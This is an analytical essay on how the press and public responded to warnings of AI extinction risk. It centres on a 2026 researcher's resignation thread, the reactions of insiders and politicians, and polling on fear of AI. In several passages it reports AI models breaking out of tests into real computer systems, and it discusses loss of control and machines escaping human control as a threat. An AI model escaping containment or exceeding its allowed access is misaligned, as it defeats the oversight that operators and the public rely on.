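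Newspaper coverage of AI's dangers has had little detectable connection with share prices. Shen sorted The Wall Street Journal's coverage from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and tested whether shares that tended to move with each type earned different returns. Only misinformation had a reliable link, worth about half a percentage point a month. Coverage of misinformation mostly peaked when there was news about AI laws and regulation, so investors were probably reacting to policy. None of the newspaper's recurring themes fell into the category for failures of AI systems themselves, which would include loss of control.

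### Does the press spread hype or laugh off a real danger?

Some critics of this coverage say journalists repeat what AI companies want people to hear, while others say journalists treat a serious risk as a fringe concern.

Vicsek and colleagues provide the best numbers for the first complaint. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, and in 12% of those that quoted no such person. University researchers could also count as having a stake if they were describing their own inventions. The choice of source may not cause the whole difference, because a reporter covering a product launch and one covering a scandal call different people. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. Costs dominated in 38% of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, but in 7% of The Wall Street Journal's.

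That evidence predates ChatGPT and concerns praise for AI. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) extends the complaint to warnings of doom. Kayser-Bril argues that tobacco companies defended themselves by asking for more research into present harm, whereas AI companies talk about future harm so that present harm looks small. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 but didn't pause. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules.

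This sequence suggests that the companies benefited from the warnings, but it doesn't show that they planned to, and Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret agreement. The pause letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop, which people trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, included duties, absent from the Commission's original proposal, for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

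Evidence for the second complaint includes the laughter at the White House, how rarely the subject appears, and its association in newspapers with science fiction and weapons. Anthis and colleagues used software to find words that occur in similar contexts in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, published between 2018 and 2024. On Twitter, one cluster contained "take over", "wipe out", "singularity" and "utopia". In the newspapers, "dystopian" clustered with "science fiction", and "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons".

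But a share of 7% does not show neglect, because nobody can say what the right share would be. People will find it too low or too high depending on how likely they think extinction is. Existential danger also received almost four times as much attention as AI's environmental damage, which is already happening. The counts don't separate respectful coverage from ridicule, so Marche's review and Shariatmadari's would each add one article to the same category.

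## Why did a warning in September 2026 spread so widely?

Between 2022 and 2024, only about one in fourteen news articles on AI's harms mentioned an existential danger. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher with almost no following, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Within a week, discussion of the danger had spread from AI laboratories to Washington and Beijing. More famous people had been saying similar things for years, so something besides the argument must have helped this warning spread.

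### From 8 to 13 September

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. He did most of this work at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September he announced that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over.

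The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story about Coxon at 7.46 pm Eastern time that evening, and his thread followed at 8.04, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a hostile commentary. The same commentary puts Evan Hubinger's reply at 9.27. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, said that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

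The first post had about 123 million views after a day, according to Amuse on X, and 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). Nearly three-quarters of the views in those five days therefore came in the first 24 hours, so events after Wednesday evening can't explain most of the spread. Those events include the most prominent endorsement, from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He published an essay calling for slower development on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

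*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS, reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, and one person who sees a post three times can add three views.

### Warnings that travelled less

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, compares Coxon's resignation with earlier warnings. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 with a post that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and drew about 1 million views in two days. Fortune says its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article and an editor checked it. paddo gives nearly the same counts in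 a post three days later, but he cites Fortune elsewhere in the post, so he may have copied them. Even if Leike's true figure were three times as high, Coxon's would be about nine times that.

| Warning | Views | Had the public learned of AI models breaking out of tests? | Had most Americans turned against new data centres? | Did serving staff agree in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | Made in the press | No | No | – |
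| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | No | No, according to paddo |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | No | Opinion was turning | No, according to paddo |
| Open letter from AI company staff, July 2026 | No count | Yes | Yes | Yes, more than 1,100 signed |
| Coxon, September 2026 | About 123 million in 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The July letter is the most useful comparison. Its signatories, who included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By then the first break-out was public and opinion had turned against data centres. Insider support and these two conditions were evidently not enough together, since Lichtenberg found that no earlier episode produced a political response comparable to September's.

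The letter did not feature a person who had given something up, and it had no sentence about everyone dying. paddo doubts that Coxon's warning spread because of its message, since safety researchers had been resigning with the same message for two years, and Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical". But the wording was quite different. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril". Coxon named an event and a date, and attributed the belief to the people building the technology. Hubinger then added a probability, whereas most forecasts reach the public with fewer of these elements.

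The warning's wide spread may be consistent with the test in which extinction came last among six themes. People in that test were asked which message would make them act, and people may share a shocking claim without believing it or acting on it.

Coxon's post had fewer reposts per view than Sharma's. It had 164,000 reposts by 13 September, about one for every thousand views, while Sharma's had about 5,000, or one for every two hundred. The comparison is rough, because reposting tends to become rarer as a post moves beyond the people who already care about its subject. Still, it suggests that much of Coxon's reach came from large accounts and X's own recommendations. The billionaire Bill Ackman quoted the post as worrying, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026), and the singer Sheryl Crow wrote about it on Instagram.

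### Did the replies make it spread?

paddo thinks the thread went viral because "the building confirmed it". After earlier resignations, he writes, the companies' staff stayed silent. This time Hubinger and Marks agreed publicly, their colleague Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist urged extreme caution.

AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden an opinion see others express it and decide they can too. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he reports that a Google engineer resigned soon afterwards, saying AI was already progressing too fast. The idea fits the insiders well, since Coxon had written that executives who sounded sensible in the press "express fear privately".

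It is less clear whether the insiders' replies caused the public reaction. *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says that Hubinger and others replied within minutes, but Hubinger took 83 minutes according to Amuse on X's timeline. Nobody appears to have published the thread's view count at 9.27 pm, when he replied, or how fast views were rising before and after. Those figures would show whether his reply set off the surge or came after it had started.

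Many readers also overestimated what the replies confirmed. The replies are good evidence that people at AI companies believe AI could kill everyone, as Coxon had claimed, but much weaker evidence that AI could do so, because the colleagues who replied work in the same companies, read the same research and talk to one another.

### Break-ins, power bills and a newspaper exclusive

Coxon told Wired that his warning broke through when so many others had not because it was "basically a question of timing", and he pointed to the summer's incidents, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had got out of tests and into real computer systems, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth such incident in the week he resigned. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects,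 compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground, which the break-ins and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had dried by September.

Sharma resigned before the incidents, so his small audience fits this explanation. But most people in the August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in until the moderators mentioned it. The incidents may have mattered more because they prepared journalists, politicians and people with large followings, who then spread the thread to everyone else.

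Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Three separate trackers found that opposition became the majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in one survey worried about rising electricity prices, and polls found more opposition to a local data centre than to a nuclear plant. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict construction. The explanation is plausible because people who resent an industry have a reason to share an accusation against it, but none of these polls measured whether opponents of data centres were more likely to see, share or believe Coxon's posts. The break-ins and the backlash also came within months of each other, so comparing five warnings cannot separate their effects.

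David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, suspects that the spread was coordinated. The Journal's exclusive appeared 18 minutes before the thread. Three people from AI policy groups, including Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, quoted the thread within 15 minutes, and Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Amuse on X adds that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supports several such groups. Part of this funding link is weak, because one of the three worked for the AI Policy Network, while the grant listed in the article went to the AI Policy Institute. The article also concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

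Some planning certainly took place. Coxon told an interviewer that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified his statements, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination and doubts that anyone involved expected the result. Giving a newspaper a story in advance is ordinary practice. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, argues that no manufactured campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, or the AI industry would have a better image. That is a good reason to think coordination alone was not enough, though it may have started the spread. The same groups had promoted similar warnings for years to much smaller audiences.

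### Availability cascades

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, in which people hear a claim often, so it comes easily to mind and seems more plausible. They then repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can involve coordination, because some campaigners, whom Kuran and Sunstein called "availability entrepreneurs", try to start or steer one.

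A cascade can amplify a true claim or a false one. A related model, the information cascade, shows how. Suppose a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and each person has private evidence that is right 60% of the time. The first two people to speak both say it is true. The third has evidence against it, but the other two outweigh her, so she reasonably agrees with them. So does everyone after her, whatever their own evidence. The crowd will follow the first two into error 16% of the time if the rumour is false (0.4 × 0.4), and to the right answer 36% of the time if it is true (0.6 × 0.6).

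The crowd's agreement is therefore some evidence for the rumour, because this kind of agreement is 2.25 times as likely when the rumour is true as when it is false. But it is only as much evidence as two independent opinions would provide, whether the crowd contains a hundred people or a hundred million.

Lichtenberg likewise concludes that the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's. He adds that small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide which of several similar warnings sets off a cascade. This makes the theory hard to test on one case, since it fits almost any post that spreads. It can explain why a warning kept spreading once it had started, but nobody could have used it on 7 September to predict that Coxon's warning would set off a cascade.

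### Why 10% sounded like a safety alarm

Hubinger's job made his 10% figure sound like an engineering result based on tests and records of past failures. Airliner designers aim to keep any catastrophic system failure rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and by that standard a 10% risk would justify grounding the fleet.

Axios observed that, among AI researchers, such a figure can be a rough expression of uncertainty. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the practice to a late-night student discussion and questions the basis for the estimates. They also vary widely among people in the same field. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave 70% if governments and companies did not intervene, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

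However, a sincere estimate of 10% is no smaller for being uncertain. Suppose a researcher thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Her overall estimate is 10%, and anyone deciding today whether to board the plane should treat it like an engineer's well-tested 10%. But her estimate could change much more than the engineer's as she learns more. Outsiders were wrong to take the warning's figure as a measurement, but they had good reason to be alarmed that the person responsible for the problem could not give a lower number and had no plan he considered adequate.

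Readers were more likely to miss when the danger would arise. Hubinger stressed that today's models pose relatively little risk and that he feared future systems able to improve themselves. TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje* reports that Coxon told CNN current models might break into systems and damage infrastructure but were not clever enough to cause extinction. Those remarks reached far fewer people than the thread did.

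### Salesmanship or confession

Anthropic's planned flotation, which could value the company at $2 trillion, gave people an obvious reason to suspect fear marketing. Coxon had tried to head off the charge by writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He then told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, because Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest and he had left after four. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* adds that he still owns a stake in OpenAI. Talk of all-powerful AI could in principle raise that stake's value, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

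International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that the researcher was at OpenAI until July, which would mean he had been at Anthropic for about two months when he gave the September warning. His own account is at least internally consistent, since the four months he said he had served and the two he had left add up to six.

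The companies' behaviour is also evidence against a planned campaign. Anthropic's official response to CBS praised its safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Mowshowitz argues that companies trying to spread such warnings would not discourage their staff from discussing them, and that worried employees would not feel they had to resign to speak.

Cal Newport, the computer scientist who had complained of "doom trolling", responded to the posts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He wrote that employees of an American company were admitting to building what they believed was a weapon of mass destruction and showed no interest in stopping. He does not think agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He thinks Hubinger's fear really concerns one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and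 few safety checks that runs for days without supervision. He argues that companies could stop developing such agents with almost no loss of revenue.

Newport's proposal would address the summer's break-ins, but he has probably misread Hubinger, who considered present systems fairly safe and was worried about future self-improving ones. A company that gave up hacking agents could still build the kind of self-improving system Hubinger fears.

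Lambert believes Coxon is sincere but thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. He blames a "religious energy" inside the leading laboratories for distorting their employees' judgement. He thinks cyberattacks and biological weapons deserve serious attention, and he worries most that the episode will push people to extremes, with enthusiasts dismissing every safety measure as the product of mass delusion. The critic Gary Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his account of the companies' thinking plausible and disconcerting.

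Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon never said what people were supposed to do, although he had suggested agreements between American companies to pace their work and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. Those were steps for governments and executives, and they gave frightened readers nothing they could do themselves.

### What politicians and companies did next

On Wednesday Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the thread "highly concerning" on the talk show *The View*. He recalled that Elon Musk had told him on Cruz's podcast the year before that AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity. Cruz had already heard of the danger, but now a daytime television audience had too. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" for a bill requiring an AI kill switch. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an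 international treaty on superintelligence.

Much of this activity had begun earlier. Cruz and Bernie Sanders were already working on separate bills. According to Mowshowitz, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had won over Greg Casar, Sanders's co-sponsor on the proposed ban on superintelligence. The clearest sign of a change in Congress was a meeting in Washington that Nate Soares, the book's co-author, had arranged with one representative. About six members came through, asking how much time was left and what they should do. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that AI's salience among voters also grew as much in a week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

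It is harder to tell whether Coxon's thread prompted Amodei's essay of 12 September, which came four days later and raised two of the same concerns, self-improving AI and the Hugging Face break-in. Both concerns predate Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's co-founders had signed the July letter on pacing, and OpenAI's leaders had given their own warning days before he quit. Coxon may have hastened the essay, or made it easier for rival chief executives to support a slowdown, as several did that week. paddo notes that Amodei agreed about the problem but not the remedy, since he wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

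The Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) ran a headline crediting a 27-year-old's tweet with postponing a trillion-dollar share sale. Sam Altman had said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. But according to the article, OpenAI may have been planning the delay anyway. Anthropic, the company Coxon had left, kept to its own plan to go public for the time being.

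President Trump responded that the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering. Coxon had written that incidents like the one at Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible, but that the world did not seem to be on track to prevent a global race, according to the translation of his thread in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*.

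## What does the public now believe, and does it act on it?

In the weeks after Coxon's posts, three polls found most Americans worried about AI. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. CBS News and YouGov questioned 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure of the three, with 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

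Other recent polls produced lower numbers. In an October 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov, 53% feared that AI could destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 16% chose AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people in August 2026 to name three possible causes themselves, 34% named AI.

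| Poll | Date | People | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,128 adults | Which causes of extinction are likeliest? (a list, up to three choices) | 16% chose AI |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is AI to make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
| Existential Risk Observatory | August 2026 | About 300 adults | Which three events could cause extinction within 100 years? (no list) | 34% named AI |
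| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

### One set of opinions, four numbers

Different dates and samples explain some of the spread, but differences between the questions would produce much of it even if everyone's opinions stayed the same. Suppose that, of 100 people, 27 think AI will probably make humanity extinct. Another 36 think it probably won't, but see a moderate risk. Ten more think the risk is small but are concerned because extinction would be so bad. The other 27 are not worried. A pollster would get 27% by asking whether extinction is likely, 63% by asking whether the risk is at least moderate, and 73% by asking whether people are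 concerned.

A fourth pollster asks the same 100 people to name three possible causes of extinction. Some of the 27 who expect AI to end humanity will forget to mention it, and some of the 36 will list it after nuclear war and a pandemic. If 20 of the first group and 14 of the second name AI, the result is 34%.

Quinnipiac's wording makes it easy to agree. The question is about a threat that "could potentially" arise, so someone who puts the chance at 1% can honestly be somewhat concerned. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because people can take it to mean how bad the event would be or how much they worry about it given how unlikely it is.

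The Observatory's question makes AI a harder answer to give, because respondents have to think of it themselves and can name only three causes. Yet YouGov's figure of 16% in August 2025 was lower than the 24% that the Observatory found that December, even though YouGov showed people a list, which can remind them of dangers they had forgotten. This may be partly because YouGov asked for the likeliest causes and its list included ten alternatives to AI, such as asteroids and the bees dying out. The Observatory also recruits through Prolific, whose users may follow technology more closely than most people. On YouGov's list, 3% chose a zombie apocalypse, so careless or joking answers probably account for a few points of any poll on this subject.

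Competition between answers can even reverse a difference between parties. In the YouGov poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats chose climate change. Democrats may have worried about AI as much as Republicans did but used up their choices on other dangers.

### Has concern grown?

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked its question five times, so the trend is more informative than any single figure. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. With about 300 people in each survey, chance can easily move that figure by five points either way. But a ten-point rise between two such surveys would happen by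 chance less than one time in a hundred.

The latest rise averaged 1.25 points a month, the same rate as in the four months after ChatGPT came out. Between April 2023 and December 2025 the rate was under half a point a month. The Observatory attributes the acceleration to faster progress in AI and to the summer's incidents of AI models breaking out of tests, which drew heavy news coverage. This explanation is plausible, but the Observatory has only five measurements. Coxon's posts can't have contributed, because they came in September.

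Concern fell in surveys that name AI in the question, even as more people named AI unprompted. In April 2023, days after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share was 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November, and 36% in a late 2024 survey with nearly the same question, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* As a danger becomes familiar, it may come to mind more easily while worrying people less.

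Concern has since risen again, mainly on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Views of AI's effect on daily life have changed less. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the break-ins and Coxon's resignation.

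Polls since September have asked different questions, so they can't show whether the alarm has faded. An Associated Press and NORC poll published in October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

### What people fear, and who fears it

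People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News found the same order. A campaign about machines escaping control therefore addresses the fear that fewer people put first, although the two fears overlap, since a person could use an AI agent that then does more than its user intended.

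Many Americans also fear what AI will do to politics and the economy. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears questioned 1,221 adults in April 2026. AI harming the political process ranked third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid of it, about the same share as feared that someone they love would fall seriously ill. AI harming the economy ranked seventh. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. But Chapman had not asked specifically about these fears before, so the ranking doesn't show that they had grown.

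The gap between American parties is small in some polls and large in others. About 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to figures in Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. The Turkish newspaper reported these as the shares who chose "moderate" alone, which can't be right, because only 26% of the whole sample chose it. The gap was wider when The Economist and YouGov asked about the risks of AI in general a few days later. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

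This division may be recent. In the October 2025 survey of 403 people about 16 concerns, Clearer Thinking found that politics had no significant effect on overall worry and that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation between people. A sample that small could have missed a modest party gap, but probably not one as wide as 53% versus 29%.

Younger Americans are more worried about AI than older ones. The AP poll found that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people aged 60 or over, and 21% of those under 30 chose AI from YouGov's list, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over. In Russia, older people are more worried. Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 Russians in November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Among people aged 18 to 29, 49% said justified, and the share rose with each age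 group to 68% among those over 60. Overall, 59% said justified, which Komsomolskaya Pravda reported as "more than 60%".

Outside the United States and Russia, most of the evidence concerns AI in general. NatCen (2025), which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found that British people with right-wing views were more likely to see benefits in a range of AI uses. This matches the American pattern in 2026, but does not show whether the British left fears extinction more.

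### Support that costs nothing

In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. The pause option described AI as already good enough and a pause as a way to reduce the risks, so people who liked their current chatbot could still choose it. A larger share of Harris voters (58%) than Trump voters (44%) supported a pause. In the whole sample, 22% didn't know, a higher share than among either Harris or Trump voters, so people who had backed neither candidate were probably the least sure.

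As the AI Policy Institute's June survey had shown, support for stopping AI development falls when people can choose something milder. A Quinnipiac University poll offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A pollster could report this as 30% wanting a halt or 77% wanting at least a slowdown. An even larger share, 86%, supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Gallup had found a large majority for a similar trade-off in 2025, including 79% of Republicans.

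Voters rarely rank AI as a top issue. In Jain's poll, 6% put it among their top two issues. Another 25% thought extinction by AI likely but did not rank AI that high, and only about 2% thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. Most of the 6% must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or electricity bills. Coxon's posts raised AI's salience, but it remained far from the top. In the midterm elections two months later, voters most often named the economy as their main issue, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

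However, data centres affected how people voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called them a major factor, though not the most important one, and that large majorities opposed building a data centre in their community.

People also keep using AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) found that 51% of Americans had used it for research, up from 37% a year earlier, even as their opinion of it worsened. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey the same year, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, though the general outlook was negative.

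People can sincerely fear AI and keep using it. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses its help without measurably changing the chance of catastrophe, and someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals or governments has no particular reason to stop asking it for recipes. In 2023, YouGov found that the people who used AI most were the most worried, with 63% of frequent users concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Chapman found the reverse in 2026 when it asked about politics, with 46% of weekly users afraid, compared with 55% of people who never used AI. The two questions differ, and the early users of 2023 may have been unusually well informed about the warnings.

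### Forty-three people in a hundred, then three

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether people act on their beliefs. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 about the effect of AI and robots on work, not about extinction.

Only 24% of people knew that chatbots work by prediction, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Two-thirds thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

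Battiston and colleagues then offered all participants a choice of three Change.org petitions: an optimistic one in favour of AI, a pessimistic one about protecting workers and a balanced one. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

Signing a petition was less convenient than it could have been. Battiston and colleagues wanted to show the link as soon as people chose a petition, but the polling company didn't allow this. The link instead came on the final screen, when people had finished the survey and had little reason to go on. They also had to use a public website to sign. On the other hand, Battiston and colleagues scale the 3% up to 6.8 million American signatures, which assumes that every adult would first take a long survey about AI.

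The researchers also tested whether a politician could mobilise people. Before the petitions, they randomly assigned each person to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement reduced the share willing to sign a petition by 3.0 points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no detectable effect. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad, because the study did not find this effect for the pessimistic statement.

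Parties gain from issues that drive their supporters and opponents apart, as immigration often does. Battiston and colleagues think parties had left AI alone partly because it did not have this effect. The statements about AI mostly weakened the opinions people already had. Optimists who read them tended to move to the balanced petition or sign nothing. Among people who signed on the website, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. A warning also gave the left no advantage, because all three statements raised support for redistribution by a similar amount. Parties may also hesitate because nobody yet knows who will gain from AI and who will lose.

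When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the effects on policy had disappeared. Half said they had become politically active on the subject or would, but this mostly meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

The study predates the anger about data centres, the break-ins and the widening gap between liberals and conservatives, so its explanation may be becoming outdated. A party that wanted to make AI a partisan issue now has more public anger and division to draw on, but it would start with little trust. In the AP poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party better equipped to handle it.

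### Shallow belief, helplessness or no way to act

People may fear AI without acting on it because they don't believe in the danger as firmly as their answers suggest. If 17% of adults were truly convinced that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, about one person in six should have little interest in any other issue, but Jain's poll and the petitions suggest that isn't the case. The reasons Rethink Priorities collected from people who reject the warnings were often casual, and there is little reason to expect that people who agree with the warnings have thought about them more carefully.

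Suspicion that the warnings are marketing explains less of the public's response than commentators might expect. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI company chiefs sincerely believed AI could destroy humanity, while 26% called such warnings a marketing strategy. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in these companies' leaders, but people can distrust leaders they consider sincere.

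A second explanation is that people believe in the danger but feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the AP that he feared losing his job to self-driving lorries, and also mentioned *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said. Climate change offers a parallel. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties had not seen a huge surge. But shallow belief could explain this equally well, since the young people may not have meant "doomed" literally either.

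The third explanation is that people would act if they had a way to. Opposition to data centres is the best evidence for this, because local residents can object to a data centre's site, permit or power supply but can't vote on superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate forms of hostility towards AI. If that is correct, the protests against data centres don't show that people would campaign against extinction if they could. Data centres also threaten to raise household bills, which gives people a reason to object to them that is unrelated to superintelligence.

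The petitions are some evidence against the idea that people only need an opportunity to act, because Battiston and colleagues gave them one and few took it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a petition on an unfamiliar website is a weak opportunity, much like Leventhal's tetanus leaflets without the map to the clinic. A fairer test would give worried people something easier to do, such as sending their own representative a ready-made message about a bill due for a vote. If few sent it, shallow belief or helplessness would be the better explanation. Researchers could then separate those two by truthfully telling half the people that such messages had changed votes before. This should encourage people who feel helpless and make little difference to those whose belief is shallow.

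The low priority people give AI today may also be a poor guide to what they would do after a disaster. Jain compares AI with abortion in American politics. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but did little to show how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Something similar may be true of AI. In Jain's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already arrived.
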